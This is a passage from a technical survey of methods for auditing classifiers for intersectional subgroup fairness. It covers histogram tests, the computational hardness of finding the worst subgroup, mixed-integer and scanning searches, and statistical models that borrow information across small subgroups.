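Measured in percentage points, the estimates improve as the number of bars grows. *ℓₚ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (Waggoner, 2014) shows that about 1/ε² people are enough to estimate every bar to within ε, however many bars there are. *Improved Distribution Estimation in ℓ∞* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Livshitz, 2026) proves that for large samples the hardest case, up to a constant factor, is a histogram with two equal bars. If n people are spread evenly over N bars, the main term in the paper's bound on the largest error is proportional to √(log N / (N·n)), which shrinks as N grows.

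But the bars shrink faster. In a histogram of 10,000 bars, the average bar holds 0.01% of people, so a margin of 1 percentage point would be 100 times its height. Waggoner points out that if every bar in two histograms is very short, the histograms count as close by this measure even when they have no bar in common, so two populations with completely different features would pass.

The auditor needs a Δ of about 0.005 percentage points to notice that a typical bar is twice or half as high as it should be. Suppose the auditor uses that margin on a subgroup of 1,000 people whose features follow the reference population exactly, with all 10,000 reference bars equal. Every empty bar in the subgroup's histogram is 0.01 points too low, and every occupied bar is at least 0.09 points too high. All 10,000 bars violate the margin, so the subgroup fails on the first bar drawn.

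By a normal approximation, keeping the chance of such a false alarm to 5% across all 10,000 bars takes about 83 subgroup members per bar, or 830,000 people. Checking only 300 random bars reduces this to about 57 per bar, because fewer estimates have to be right at once. The auditor still needs about 570,000 people, two-thirds as many as before, because the auditor can't recruit members only for the selected bars without knowing people's features beforehand. If the subgroup is 1% of the public, finding 570,000 members takes a random sample of 57 million.

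COMPAS is far too small for this. A histogram of ten scores and ten age bands has 100 cells, so the dataset's 7,000 defendants average 70 per cell. Adding two more features with ten bands each would lower the average to 0.7, even before the auditor singles out a subgroup.

### When few bars violate the margin

If only one of the N bars is wrong (ρ = 1/N), random selection barely reduces the number of checks. An auditor who never repeats a bar must check 95% of them for a 95% chance of finding the wrong one, as the table shows. Martinez Matilla and Marecek acknowledge that their test misses violations more than half the time when one comparison in a thousand is over the threshold. According to the formula, this happens whenever the test selects fewer than 693 bars.

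Sampling people can work much better than sampling bars in this situation. Waggoner describes a die with a million faces, one of which comes up 1 percentage point more often than it should. A few hundred rolls are enough to detect the bias, because that face will come up several times and hardly any other will come up twice. An auditor who checked faces at random would need about 3 million draws to have a 95% chance of checking the biased one.

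Unless Δ shrinks, the largest possible share of bars that violate the margin falls as features are added. Each histogram adds up to 100%, so the absolute differences between two of them add up to at most 200 percentage points. With Δ at 1 point, at most 200 bars can violate the margin. That is 2% of 10,000 bars, for which 149 draws are enough, but 0.02% of a million bars, for which the auditor needs about 15,000. For a fixed Δ, the selection therefore has to grow in proportion to N, which is exponential in the number of features. Theorem 8 avoids this growth only by holding ρ fixed.

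It's also unclear how often the auditor needs to select bars. A bar that is empty in both histograms can't violate the margin, and a dataset of 7,000 people fills at most 7,000 bars, however many features it has. A computer can list the occupied bars and compare them all in a fraction of a second. With 20 features of ten bands each, there would be 10^20 bars, and a random selection of any practical size would almost certainly contain only empty ones, so every subgroup would pass. For data on individuals, the complete comparison is therefore faster and more reliable than subsampling, which the paper presents as a way to avoid doubly exponential running times. Random selection makes more sense when each comparison is expensive, as with the statistics office that charges by the figure.

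### The toolkit

Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) present *humancompatible.detect*, a free Python toolkit that includes both this test and Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD). MSD searches all conjunctions for the one with the largest discrepancy, while the histogram test checks a user-specified subgroup against a chosen Δ.

Their demonstration uses invented data with three races (green, blue and purple), four age bands and a yes-or-no outcome. Approval rates are equal across races and across age bands, but one combination of race and age is at a disadvantage. MSD identifies this subgroup as blue people aged 0 to 18 and gives a value of 0.111. By the definition of MSD, the subgroup's share of the approved differs from its share of the rejected by 11.1 percentage points. The researchers then add gender to the data and run the histogram test on women with Δ = 0.125. The data for women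 fail the test.

*L-infinity histogram gap*, HumanCompatible's documentation for the test, shows that the user names a subgroup by one value of one attribute, such as gender = F, and gets back True or False. In the source code from a test build of the documentation, which may differ from the current release, the program first keeps only people with a positive outcome. For gender = F, it then compares the mix of the other protected attributes among the remaining women with the mix among everyone who remains.

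This comparison leaves out the approval rate. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 30% of women, and approved women have the same mix of races and ages as approved men. Their histograms are identical, so women pass at any Δ. MSD would easily detect the disparity. If there are as many women as men, women make up 33% of the approved and 64% of the rejected, so MSD is at least 0.30. Yet HumanCompatible's package page describes the histogram test as measuring whether a subgroup gets the positive outcome more or less often than the general trend.

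By default, the code also makes only one fewer comparison than checking every bar once, which would catch any violation. For N bars, it makes N − 1 random draws, with repeats allowed, and never draws the last bar. The gender example has 12 bars, one for each combination of race and age. If only one of the first 11 violated the margin, the test would miss it 35% of the time. With many bars, this rate approaches 37%.

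Users also need to be careful when choosing Δ, because the code compares densities, which are shares divided by the width of each bar, and the width depends on how many categories each attribute has. With three races and four age bands, the densities are twice the shares, so a Δ of 0.125 corresponds to 6.25 percentage points. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the densities are 1,024 times the shares, so the same Δ corresponds to about 0.012 percentage points.

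The package page recommends the test to users who want to be sure that a dataset meets a limit on bias for all its subgroups. HumanCompatible's main documentation repeats the formula from Theorem 8 but defines n as the number of subgroups, while the paper defines it as the number of features. Theorem 8 covers only one comparison, so a user with several subgroups has to enlarge the selection and run the test on each one.

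## Proofs about the computing time needed to find the worst subgroup

With 40 yes-or-no attributes, about 9,500 people are enough to estimate P(g, D = 1) to within 5 percentage points for every conjunction g. But there are 3^40 conjunctions, or about 12 quintillion, so a computer that checked a billion of them every second to find the worst subgroup would take 385 years.

A larger family of subgroups isn't always harder to search. An auditor can find the worst union of cells by deciding on each cell separately, as with total variation, and including every cell whose acceptance rate is above the overall rate. Conjunctions don't allow this because adding a condition such as "over 60" to "women" removes the people in many cells at once, and whether that increases the gap depends on the other conditions.

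### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in the theory of machine learning. In this problem, an algorithm receives examples labelled yes or no and a family of rules for predicting the labels. "Agnostic" means that none of the rules has to fit the labels well, and "weak" means that the algorithm only has to predict slightly better than chance. Whenever some rule in the family has an error rate of at most ½ − ε, the algorithm must quickly find one with an error rate of at most ½ − ε′, where ε′ can be smaller than ε.

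In an audit, the examples are people described by their protected attributes, and the labels are the model's decisions. Each subgroup then gives a prediction rule: the model accepts members and rejects everyone else. If the model accepts half of all people,

accuracy of the rule = ½ + 2p · (acceptance rate in the subgroup − ½),

where p is the subgroup's share. The second term is twice the size-weighted gap, with a plus or minus sign. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants belong to a subgroup, and the model accepts 16 of them and 34 of the other 80. The size-weighted gap is 6 points. The rule is right about the 16 accepted members and the 46 rejected non-members, so its accuracy is 62%. If the model accepted members less often than average, the opposite rule would predict better than chance.

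This equation is a special case of a lemma that Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) prove in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*. Kearns and colleagues use looser inequalities, which lose a factor of about two but lead to the same conclusion.

An auditor can use a good learning algorithm to find a subgroup the model treats unfairly. If some subgroup has a size-weighted gap of 6 points, some rule predicts the model's decisions with 62% accuracy, and the algorithm will find a rule with an accuracy of, say, 58%. That rule identifies a subgroup with a gap of 4 points, which proves the model unfair even if it isn't the worst subgroup.

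The reverse direction shows that auditing is hard. Suppose someone has a fast auditing algorithm and wants to use 40 symptoms to predict whether a patient has a disease that half of the patients have. They can present the symptoms as protected attributes and the diagnoses as a model's decisions. The algorithm can't distinguish this from a real audit, because a model may use information that the auditor can't see, so any pattern of decisions is possible. If some rule predicts the disease with 62% accuracy, it corresponds to a subgroup with a 6-point gap, and the subgroup that the audit finds gives a rule that is better than chance. A fast audit would therefore solve every weak agnostic learning problem for the same family of rules, including those that researchers believe no fast algorithm can solve.

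The argument also covers false positive rates if the auditor keeps only people with a negative true outcome. It assumes a 50% acceptance rate because accuracy can be misleading at other rates. If a model accepts 5% of people, for example, predicting rejection for everyone is 95% accurate but reveals no disparity. Němeček and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by giving accepted and rejected people equal total weight. The accuracy of the best conjunction, or of its opposite, is then ½ + MSD/2, so an MSD of 0.11 corresponds to an accuracy of 55.5%.

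### What the hardness results cover

Learning theorists had already shown that weak agnostic learning is intractable even for simple rules. From this, Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no audit can run in time polynomial in the number of attributes. The result holds for subgroups defined by conjunctions and for those defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum (linear threshold groups).

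A typical dataset may still be easy to audit. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each population separately, so a learning method that predicts a model's decisions well on one dataset can also audit the model on that dataset. Kearns and colleagues rely on this when they use ordinary learning methods as auditors.

An auditor often needs to check far fewer than all 3^d conjunctions. A subgroup's size-weighted gap can't exceed its share of the population, so an auditor looking for gaps of at least 5 points can skip any subgroup below 5% of the population, along with every subgroup inside it. If 40 attributes are independent and evenly split, only conjunctions that fix at most four attributes are large enough. A computer can check all of these, about 1.5 million, in seconds.

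Skipping small subgroups helps less when many combinations of attributes describe large ones. Suppose the 40 attributes are rare medical conditions, each affecting 1% of people. For any list of these conditions, the subgroup of people with none of them includes at least 60% of the population, and there are about 1.1 trillion such lists.

### Populations that follow a bell curve

The populations in the hardness proofs may be unlike any real one, so Hsu and colleagues looked for an efficient audit in a simpler setting. In this setting, people's attributes are numerical and follow independent bell curves (a standard Gaussian distribution), and the subgroups are linear threshold groups, also called halfspaces. A halfspace is homogeneous if its boundary passes through the center of the population, so that it contains exactly half the people. For example, everyone whose weighted sum of age and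 income is above average forms a homogeneous halfspace.

The equivalence with weak learning wasn't enough here because boosting, the usual way to turn a weak learner into an accurate one, reweights the examples. The reweighted data no longer follow a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues instead compare subgroups of the same size. Among these, the gap is a linear function of the rule's accuracy, whatever the model's overall acceptance rate, so the most or least accurate rule identifies the worst subgroup exactly. If an auditor repeats this for sizes spaced in n equal steps between shares a and b, the worst size-weighted gap found is at most 2(b − a)/n below the true worst.

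Homogeneous halfspaces all have the same size, so one round is enough. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the model's decisions, finds the few directions in which the polynomial changes most, and tries halfspaces that face in those directions. It finds a subgroup whose gap is within 2ε of the largest, in time d^poly(1/ε). The running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks.

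The auditor can also check whether the data are close enough to a bell curve for the method to work, without increasing the order of the running time. If the data pass and the audit finds no large gap, the model is fair, up to the stated error, to every subgroup that is a homogeneous halfspace. Data on sex, race and disability would fail the check because they are categories.

### A disparity hidden in stripes

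Hsu and colleagues prove a negative result for halfspaces with any cutoff. The proof relies on the presumed difficulty of Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography. Someone chooses a secret list of weights and uses it to compute a weighted sum of each of many random lists of numbers. They add a little noise to each sum, divide by a fixed number, and publish the remainder. The task is to tell these remainders from random ones. Cryptographers believe that the time this takes grows almost exponentially with the length of the lists, and the security of some encryption depends on this.

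The proof uses the remainders to define a model's decisions. The model computes the secret weighted sum of a person's attributes, adds noise, takes the remainder, and accepts the person if the remainder is in the lower half of its range. This divides the population into thin parallel stripes of mostly accepted and mostly rejected people, and only someone who knows the secret weights knows the stripes' direction.

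*Polynomial Time Auditing of Statistical Subgroup Fairness for Gaussian Data* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows in detail that some halfspace must then have a gap. Take two halfspaces that face in opposite directions and overlap only in a narrow band inside one accepted stripe. Together they cover everyone, counting only the people in the band twice. The model accepts almost everyone in the band, so the two halfspaces can't both have the overall acceptance rate. At least one has a size-weighted gap roughly proportional to the width of a stripe. If the remainders are random, the decisions are coin flips and no subgroup has a gap. An audit that could distinguish these two cases would solve Learning With Errors.

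If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time audit can guarantee finding a gap even 1/d^100 as large as the worst one. Deciding whether an unfair halfspace exists, without identifying it, is just as hard.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends these results to homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the center. The earlier proof didn't cover them because it uses two boundaries, at least one of which has to lie away from the center. The new proof uses a single halfspace that starts at the center and extends across the stripes, the first of which is accepted. A bell curve falls with distance from the center, so each accepted stripe contains slightly more people than the rejected stripe beyond it. These surpluses add up to a gap that is again proportional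 to the stripe width.

### Why both results can be true

Homogeneous halfspaces can be audited in polynomial time for a fixed error, such as 5 points. This is compatible with the hardness proofs, which rule out efficient audits only at finer levels of precision. In those proofs, the stripes get thinner as the number of attributes, d, grows, and the gap shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d). With enough attributes, the gap is below 5 points, so an audit with that error can miss it and still meet its guarantee.

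Newer work suggests that the same is true of halfspaces with any cutoff. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a method for finding a halfspace whose accuracy is within ε of the best, in time d^O(1/ε²) plus a term that depends only on ε. The paper doesn't cover auditing, but if a model accepts half of all people, the accuracy equation turns the method directly into an audit. The paper also covers combinations of several halfspaces, such as "over 60 and earning less than $20,000". Precision now appears to matter more than the cutoff, which in 2024 seemed to separate the easy halfspaces from the hard ones.

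These theorems have little bearing on an audit with 10 or 20 attributes. For 10 attributes and an error of 10 points, d^(1/ε²) is 10^100, ignoring constants, while a computer can check all 59,049 conjunctions of 10 yes-or-no attributes in less than a second. The efficient algorithms also need d^poly(1/ε) samples, far more than the roughly d/ε² that are enough for an exhaustive search. The hardness results have just as little bearing on practice, since 1/√(ln d) falls below 0.05 only when d exceeds 10^173.

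### A mixed-integer program for conjunctions

In practice, an auditor can give the search to a general-purpose solver. Němeček and colleagues' 2025 paper expresses MSD as a mixed-integer program, a problem of maximizing a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

Let A and B be the samples from the two populations, such as accepted and rejected people. The data consist of x_ij, which is 1 if person i has attribute value j (for example, "female") and 0 otherwise. The solver chooses:

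- u_j, which is 1 if the subgroup's definition includes value j and 0 otherwise
- z_i, which indicates whether person i belongs to the subgroup
- b, which is 0 or 1 and determines whether the subgroup is more common in A or in B
- o, the difference in shares, which the solver makes as large as possible.

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| o ≤ (average z in A) − (average z in B) + 2b | Limits o to the difference in shares when b = 0 |
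| o ≤ (average z in B) − (average z in A) + 2(1 − b) | Does the same for the opposite difference when b = 1 |
| z_i ≤ 1 − u_j(1 − x_ij), for every i and j | Excludes anyone who lacks a required value |
| z_i ≥ 1 − Σ_j u_j(1 − x_ij), for every i | Includes anyone who has all the required values |
| Σ_i z_i ≥ 10 | Sets a minimum subgroup size |

If the definition is "female and over 60", a 40-year-old woman lacks a required value, so the third constraint forces her z to 0. A 70-year-old woman has both values, so the fourth constraint forces her z to 1. Since z is always 0 or 1, only the u's and b have to be whole-number variables. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 41 of these, one for each of the 40 values plus b. With 10,000 people, there are 400,000 constraints of the third kind. A smaller sample makes the program smaller, so MSD's modest sample requirement also saves computing time,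 as Němeček and colleagues point out.

The solver fixes some of the u's and lets the others take fractions such as 0.3, which makes the problem much easier. The solution gives an upper limit on o for every subgroup that fits the fixed choices. If that limit is no higher than the best difference already found, the solver can discard all those subgroups without trying each one. In the worst case, the solver still takes exponential time.

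The paper's experiments used a minimum of ten members, but auditors can change it. The minimum rarely affects the result when both samples are large. With 5,000 people in each, a subgroup with nine members can't produce a difference of more than 0.18 percentage points. But if the accepted sample has only 100 people, a subgroup with nine members could produce a difference of 9 percentage points, and the program would ignore it.

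An auditor who only needs a pass or a fail doesn't have to find the worst subgroup. In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues let the solver stop at any subgroup whose bias exceeds the permitted limit. They also apply mixed-integer programs to linear threshold groups, where the solver found worse subgroups than Kearns and colleagues' software, GerryFair, but ran out of time before proving that they were the worst.

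### Learning heuristics and subset scanning

GerryFair searches for linear threshold groups with linear regression, which is fast but can miss a disparity completely. If a model accepts only black men and white women, neither race nor sex alone is correlated with its decisions. A regression on the two attributes predicts 50% for everyone, so it identifies no group, although black men have a size-weighted gap of 12.5 points. Rule learners that add one condition at a time, such as Ripper, have a similar weakness, because neither "black" nor "male" improves the predictions by itself. Němeček and colleagues compared their program with Ripper and a simplified version of BRCG, a newer rule learner, neither of which is guaranteed to find the best rule.

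Subset scanning, in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016), searches subgroups defined by any set of values for each attribute, such as "aged 18–29 or over 70, and living in one of three regions". An attribute with ten values gives 1,023 options, compared with 11 for conjunctions. The two families of subgroups are the same when every attribute is yes-or-no.

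The scan compares predicted probabilities with what actually happened. It supposes that in some subgroup S the true odds are q times the predicted odds, and scores S by how much better this explains the outcomes:

score(S) = max over q of Σ [y_i·ln q − ln(1 − p_i + q·p_i)],

where the sum covers the members of S, p_i is the predicted probability for person i and y_i is the outcome. If a lender's model gives each of 100 people a 20% chance of default and 40 of them default, the best q is about 2.7 and the score is about 10.5. With ten people and four defaults, q is the same but the score is only about 1. Large subgroups score higher here because they provide more evidence, not because of a weight that the auditor chose.

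This score makes the search fast. For a fixed q, the score is a sum over the values of an attribute, so the best set includes every value that contributes a positive amount. When the model underestimates the risk, q is above 1, and as q rises, values drop out of the best set one at a time and never return. An attribute with ten values therefore has at most ten sets to compare, instead of 1,023.

That shortcut finds the best set for one attribute while the others stay fixed. With several attributes, the scan improves them in turn until nothing changes, then starts again from other random subgroups. Suppose a model predicts 50% for everyone, but the outcome is positive for all black men and white women and for nobody else. A scan that starts from the whole population stops immediately, because changing race or sex alone improves nothing. A scan that starts from black people finds black men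 at the next step.

Zhang and Neill use a bootstrap to judge whether a high score could be due to chance. They simulate outcomes as if the model's predictions were correct, scan each simulated dataset the same way, and compare the highest scores with the real one. The scan can't represent a union such as "black men or white women", so Kearns and colleagues overstate its scope when they object that it tries to audit all possible subgroups and risks overfitting. The bootstrap also limits false alarms, because each simulated score comes from a search as wide as the real one. But unlike a uniform guarantee, it doesn't limit the error in every subgroup's estimated gap.

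*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) adapts the scan to other definitions of fairness. It compares members of a protected class with similar people outside it, for example young women with young men.

### Ruling out a worse subgroup

Any of these methods can prove a model unfair, because the auditor can check a reported subgroup by counting its members. Far fewer can prove that no worse subgroup exists:

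| Method | Can it rule out a worse subgroup in the sample? |
|---|---|
| Checking every conjunction | Yes |
| Mixed-integer program, run to the end | Yes, among subgroups above the minimum size, if the solver makes no errors |
| Mixed-integer program, stopped early | No, but the solver gives an upper limit on the worst gap |
| Hsu and colleagues' algorithm | Yes, for homogeneous halfspaces and within the stated error, if the data pass the bell-curve test |
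| Linear regression, Ripper and BRCG | No |
| Subset scanning over several attributes | No |

Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from complicated shortcuts for discarding subgroups, either of which can make a solver wrongly report that nothing is left to find. Producing a proof of the solver's result that other software can check, without losing too much speed, was still a research problem in 2024.

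A proof of the MSD in the sample also bounds the MSD in the population. Suppose an auditor has data on ten yes-or-no attributes for 12,300 people from each of two populations, and a completed search finds an MSD of 0.08. With 95% confidence, the true MSD is between 0.03 and 0.13. If a heuristic had found the same 0.08, the auditor could still conclude that the true MSD is at least 0.03, but would have no upper limit.

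## Statistical models that borrow information across subgroups

Faster searching doesn't help an auditor who has data on only four members of a subgroup. The auditor can learn more from the same sample by assuming that subgroups resemble one another in some stated way, so that data on large subgroups can inform the estimates for small ones. Survey statisticians call this small area estimation. The assumption determines how many samples the method saves and what bias it can miss.

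### Replacing 1,024 rates with 11 numbers

The simplest assumption is that each attribute shifts the approval rate by a fixed amount, whatever a person's other attributes are:

approval rate of a cell = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d·x_d,

where x_j is 1 if members of the cell have attribute j and 0 otherwise. Suppose c is 60%, and the shifts are −10 points for women, −5 for people over 60 and −15 for disabled people. The formula then gives disabled women over 60 a rate of 30%, even if the sample contains none of them. The auditor estimates d + 1 numbers instead of 2^d rates, and everyone in the sample helps to estimate each one.

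With ten independent, evenly split attributes, about 4,200 people are enough to estimate any one cell's rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, although the sample has only about four people per cell. This figure uses a normal approximation, which gives 384 people for a single rate where Hoeffding's inequality gives 738. Estimating all 1,024 rates this accurately at once takes about 14,600 people, compared with 2.2 million for the direct method. With 20 attributes, it takes about 45,400 people instead of 3.7 billion.

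The lower bound of order K/ε² that Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved still holds. Their proof uses a model that treats one cell differently from all the others, and the additive assumption rules out such a model before the auditor sees any data.

It also rules out the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Like GerryFair's linear regression, the best additive fit predicts 50% for all four cells, which is wrong by 50 points in each. A larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. One extra term for the combination of race and sex would fix this, but an auditor who doesn't know which pair matters has to add a term for every pair. For ten attributes, the cost rises as follows:

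| Terms in the formula | Coefficients | People needed for one cell's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 11 | about 4,200 |
| Also every pair | 56 | about 21,500 |
| Also every set of three | 176 | about 67,600 |
| Every combination | 1,024 | about 393,000 |

The last formula can represent any set of rates, so it borrows nothing and is the direct method under another name.

### Multiplying single-attribute ratios

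*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* uses a multiplicative formula instead of the additive one. It measures unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two cells' approval rates or between their rejection rates. If a model approves 80% of one cell and 10% of another, the unfairness is ln 8, or about 2.1.

The paper proves that an auditor can calculate this value from one attribute at a time if the attributes are independent of one another both in the whole population and among the people who receive each decision. By Bayes' rule, each attribute then multiplies a cell's rate by a fixed factor. Suppose a model approves women at 80% of men's rate, people over 60 at 75% of younger people's rate, and disabled people at half of other people's rate. Disabled women over 60 are then approved at 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of the rate for younger men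 without a disability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three single-attribute values.

The paper acknowledges that real data almost never meet these conditions. For yes-or-no decisions, they are stricter than they look, because approval and rejection rates can't both multiply in this way unless at most one attribute is related to the decision. The example therefore satisfies the condition among approved people but not among rejected people. The conflict is small when the model approves very few people.

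When the conditions fail, the paper's main theorem adds a penalty:

log ratio ≤ (sum of the single-attribute values) + 2√2 · s/√q.

Here s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions, and q is the fraction of comparisons for which the bound may fail. Each comparison takes two random people who received the same decision and computes the ratio of that decision's rate in one person's cell to its rate in the other's. With q = 10%, even a small departure of s = 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio by 2.4, and s = 1 multiplies it by about 7,700. In the paper's experiments s averaged more than 1, and the paper acknowledges that the bounds are not very effective.

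Setting aside a fraction of comparisons also makes the audit miss some extreme discrimination. In the race-and-sex example, every accepted person comes from a cell with a 100% acceptance rate, so no comparison shows a difference and the bound is zero. If a model instead accepts 90% of black men and white women and 10% of everyone else, the rates differ ninefold in 18% of comparisons, too many to ignore at q = 10%. If the rates are 95% and 5%, they differ by a factor of 19, but in only 9.5% of comparisons, so the auditor can ignore the difference.

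The sum without the penalty is more useful as an estimate than as a bound. To improve the estimate, the paper's algorithm merges attributes into blocks. It directly estimates the rates for every combination within a block and multiplies only across blocks. At each step it chooses the merger that leaves the smallest s, provided that every combination in the new block includes sampled people who received each decision. With enough data, all the attributes end up in one block and the estimate approaches the true value. But the algorithm would never merge race and sex in the example above, because the classifier accepts no black women.

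The paper tested this estimate on 1990 US census data with eight protected attributes and samples of up to 2,000 people. It compared the merged estimate with estimating every cell directly, after adding a few imaginary people to each cell so that none was empty. Even with 2,000 real people, the direct estimates depended mostly on how many imaginary people the auditor had added, and hardly at all on how unfair the model was. The merged estimate followed the true unfairness more closely. The test included only sets of attributes for which every cell contained both decisions, so it did not show how well either method works when a model rejects everyone in a cell.

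### Letting cells depart from the pattern

A hierarchical model uses a formula such as the additive one as a starting point, and lets each cell move away from it as far as the cell's own data justify. For a cell with m sampled members, the estimate is roughly

prediction + w · (observed rate − prediction), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m).

τ is the typical distance between the cells' true rates and their predictions, which the auditor estimates from all the cells together. σ² is the variance of a single decision, at most 0.25. Suppose τ is 10 points, the formula predicts a 50% rejection rate for some cell, and the audited model rejected 90% of the cell's sampled members. With 10 members, w is 0.29 and the estimate is 61%. With 100 members the estimate is 82%, and with 1,000 it is 89%.

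Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, built a model of this kind. It works with log-odds, which keeps every estimated rate between 0% and 100%. To see how it copes with little data, they estimated the largest log ratio between two cells from 1% of a dataset, and compared the result with the median estimate of all their methods on the full data. The average errors were:

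| Method | Adult (16 cells) | COMPAS (8 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Observed rates with a simple prior | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Additive model, Bayesian | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical model, Bayesian | 0.341 | 0.393 |
| Neural network, Bayesian | 2.210 | 0.884 |

An error of 2.105 means that the ratio is off by a factor of about 8, and an error of 0.341 by a factor of 1.4. The neural network did worse than the observed rates on both datasets, so using a model does not by itself improve the estimates. The improvement came from the additive pattern, and the purely additive model did best on COMPAS. The comparison may slightly favor the additive methods, because their estimates contribute to the median used as the truth. It also covers at most 16 cells, far fewer than an audit of ten attributes would.

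Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used lasso regression, which fits the observed rates while penalizing large coefficients. It minimizes

Σ (fitted rate − observed rate)² / (sampling variance) + λ · Σ |coefficient|,

where the first sum covers the cells. There is a coefficient for each value of each attribute and another for each cell. With λ = 0, the fit reproduces the observed rates exactly. With a very large λ, every cell gets the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

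They tested the method on samples of 5,000 diabetes patient records, divided into 32 cells by race, age and gender. A quarter of the cells had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The regression's estimates were much closer to the truth than the observed rates, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer. Pulling every cell's observed rate towards a common average, without using the attributes, worked about as well.

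The confidence intervals improved much less. They were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, about the same gain as sampling 1.6 times as many people. The purely additive formula implies a more than 90-fold reduction in sample size for ten attributes, but it assumes that no cell departs from the additive pattern. The regression's intervals have to allow for such cells. An earlier Bayesian method produced narrower intervals on the same data, but they missed the true value too often.

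### Tests that adapt to a subgroup's size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) borrows less information across subgroups. It compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and chooses the test according to the amount of data. If the sample includes at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the subgroup, it uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap in acceptance rates by its estimated standard error. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which initially treats every acceptance rate as equally plausible, updates this assumption with the data, and reports a disparity if the resulting 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. The initial assumption adds a little information to each small subgroup's estimate, but the method doesn't use data from other subgroups to estimate that subgroup's acceptance rate.

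The Wald test is unreliable in tiny subgroups because it estimates zero sampling error for a subgroup's rate when all the members receive the same decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis that reprints the paper with further experiments, gives an example from the Adult dataset. In a subgroup of two people, the Wald interval for the gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval runs from −19.0 to 48.8. When the Bayesian method starts from rates in the training data instead, its interval runs from −24.0 to 1.4, so the result depends largely on the starting assumption. For a group of 1,522 people, the Wald and Bayesian intervals are nearly identical.

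The cutoff of 30 matters little. Across 20 random splits of the Adult data, every cutoff tested in the thesis between 10 and 1,000 produced between 1,096 and 1,098 reports of disparity.

### When a subgroup is too small to audit

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a subgroup's results must be for their test to report a disparity. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, a subgroup of ten needs at least six rejections. If it rejects half, a subgroup of ten needs nine. If it rejects 90%, no result in a subgroup of ten is conclusive, and the smallest subgroup that can show a disadvantage has 35 members, all of them rejected.

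These limits follow from a short formula. If the sample outside the subgroup is large enough to pin down the overall rejection rate, r, then m rejections out of m are conclusive when

r^(m+1) < 0.025.

The paper's limits apply to one subgroup at a time. For an auditor who checks 1,024 cells, a Bonferroni correction divides 0.025 by 1,024:

| Overall rejection rate | Rejections needed in a subgroup of 10 | Smallest subgroup that can show a disadvantage | Smallest when checking 1,024 cells |
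|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| 70% | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 90% | impossible | 35 | 100 |
| 95% | impossible | 71 | 207 |

A hiring model that rejects most applicants is therefore especially hard to audit for disadvantage. An auditor needs a random sample of about 36,000 people to find 35 members of a subgroup that makes up 1 in 1,024, and even then the result would be evidence of disadvantage only if the model rejected all 35.

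At low rejection rates, the test requires too little evidence of bias. If a model rejects 10% of people, the formula counts a single rejected person as conclusive evidence against the model, although chance alone would produce that result in one in ten subgroups of one person. This happens because the formula starts from the assumption that a rejection rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it.

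Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, turn the required sample size into a measure of bias. The fewer people it takes to detect a gap between two groups, the more biased the model. For error rates e₁ and e₂, the number needed from each group is

N = ½ · [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²,

where z_α and z_β depend only on how often the auditor will tolerate false alarms and misses. One face-recognition system in their data was right for 65.0% of Asian women and 79.8% of Asian men, and another for 81.6% and 94.4%. The first has the larger gap, 14.8 points compared with 12.9. But detecting it takes 154 people per group, compared with 101 for the second system, so the second system counts as more biased.

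Unlike the size-weighted gap, N depends only on the error rates, so it doesn't discount small groups. An auditor can also use N as a recruitment target. The measure applies to only two groups at a time, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues do not consider intersections.

A subgroup below the limit may still face a large disparity. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, tested 15 patient groupings. In 12 of them, it had too little data to reliably detect gaps of the size it observed, and the largest gaps had the weakest evidence. It therefore reports the smallest detectable gap next to each result. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure that counts only the part of each disparity that chance can't explain. A value of zero means the data can't establish a disparity, so training a model to reduce this measure will leave real disparities in small subgroups uncorrected.

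### Whether the model hides what the audit is looking for

Intersectionality is about people whose treatment can't be predicted from their race and sex separately, but models that borrow information pull estimates for small cells towards those predictions. In the hierarchical example, a 40-point departure from the prediction shrinks to 11 points when the cell has ten sampled members, so if the departure is real, the auditor hides most of it.

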